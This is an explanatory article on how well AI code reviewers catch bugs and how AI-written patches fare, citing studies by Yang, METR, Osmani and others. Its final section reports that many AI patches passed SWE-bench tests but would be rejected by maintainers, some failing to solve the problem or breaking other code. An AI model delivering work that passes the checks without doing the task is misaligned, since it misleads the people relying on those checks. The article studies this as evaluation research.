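Adding an AI reviewer to the original process could have stopped nearly two thirds of the bugs that reached the shared code. Replacing the human reviewers with the AI would have let through a fifth of the bugs they had caught. Both figures assume that the author acts on the AI's comments. They don't show whether people or AI catch more bugs overall, because the researchers chose to include 500 bugs that reached the shared code and 500 that people had caught.

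The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company. More of the bugs in these tasks depended on project knowledge that wasn't in the diff. The models had also certainly never seen this code in training, whereas they may have seen some of the public code. Most readers who work at a company will therefore probably get results below 71.9%.

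Across the tests, the agents missed more bugs in large pull requests that mixed several kinds of work, and when the bug depended on code elsewhere. Some were misled by inaccurate descriptions or comments. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even the best one ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. A reviewer that never runs the date filter has to work out by reading alone that the last day of the month is missing.

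Like the Claude Code team's own test set, these tests leave out any fault that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved, and Pereira and colleagues say that AI reviewers shouldn't decide what merges. Yang and colleagues' caution is worth taking seriously because they did their work at Microsoft, which sells AI review.

### Different tools, different faults

Using several AI reviewers helps less if they all overlook the same things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran tools from four companies on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

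Osmani takes this as a reason to run tools that are built differently. It is also a reason to be wary of relying on one tool. If every flag had marked a real fault, the average tool would have missed more than 70% of what the four found together. But many of the flags were surely trivial or wrong, and tools that make random mistakes would also rarely agree. The comparison also can't show whether all four tools missed the same faults, because the 617 include only what at least one of them flagged.

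Faros ran AI review on 28 merged pull requests that people had approved and reported critical findings in every one. Without some way to check those findings, it is hard to tell whether the human reviewers missed a great deal or the AI calls too many things critical. The second explanation would be more likely if all 28 changes had been running for months without trouble.

In Yang and colleagues' test, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore the project more improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%, so it makes sense for a team that wants fewer misses to try that first.

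It also matters whether AI reviewers are worse at finding the kinds of mistakes that AI makes. Yang and colleagues' tasks go back to 2015, so people wrote much of the code. Studies of AI-written faults tend to be small, because someone has to confirm each fault by hand. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, examined 2,315 pieces of code that GPT models had written in conversations with real developers, and found 56 vulnerabilities. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, which describes research on code from the same collection, calls manual checking the main bottleneck. Many snippets were incomplete, and the surrounding project was missing. With so few confirmed faults, a gap of a few percentage points between AI-written and human-written code could easily be chance.

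AI reviews also influence where human reviewers look. In a controlled study cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews focused on the places the AI had flagged. They found more minor problems than without the reviews, but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time. A person who reads only the code the AI flags adds little protection against problems the AI missed.

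Researchers at the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, the models were more likely to leave the software open to attack or add new bugs than to fix the vulnerability. Six hard cases can't establish how often agents fail to fix ordinary bugs, but they are a good reason to test a security fix by attacking the software again.

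### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

Tests are the other substitute for reading the code, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured what they miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with tests that check each solution. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

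Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR scored the AI against 68% instead of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Many of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which might make the code harder to maintain without causing an incident. Others broke something elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem. These matter most to a team relying on tests alone, because the team would have shipped them as finished work.

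METR notes that the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. It also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they were told to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Today's agents would probably do better, but a higher test score alone wouldn't prove it.
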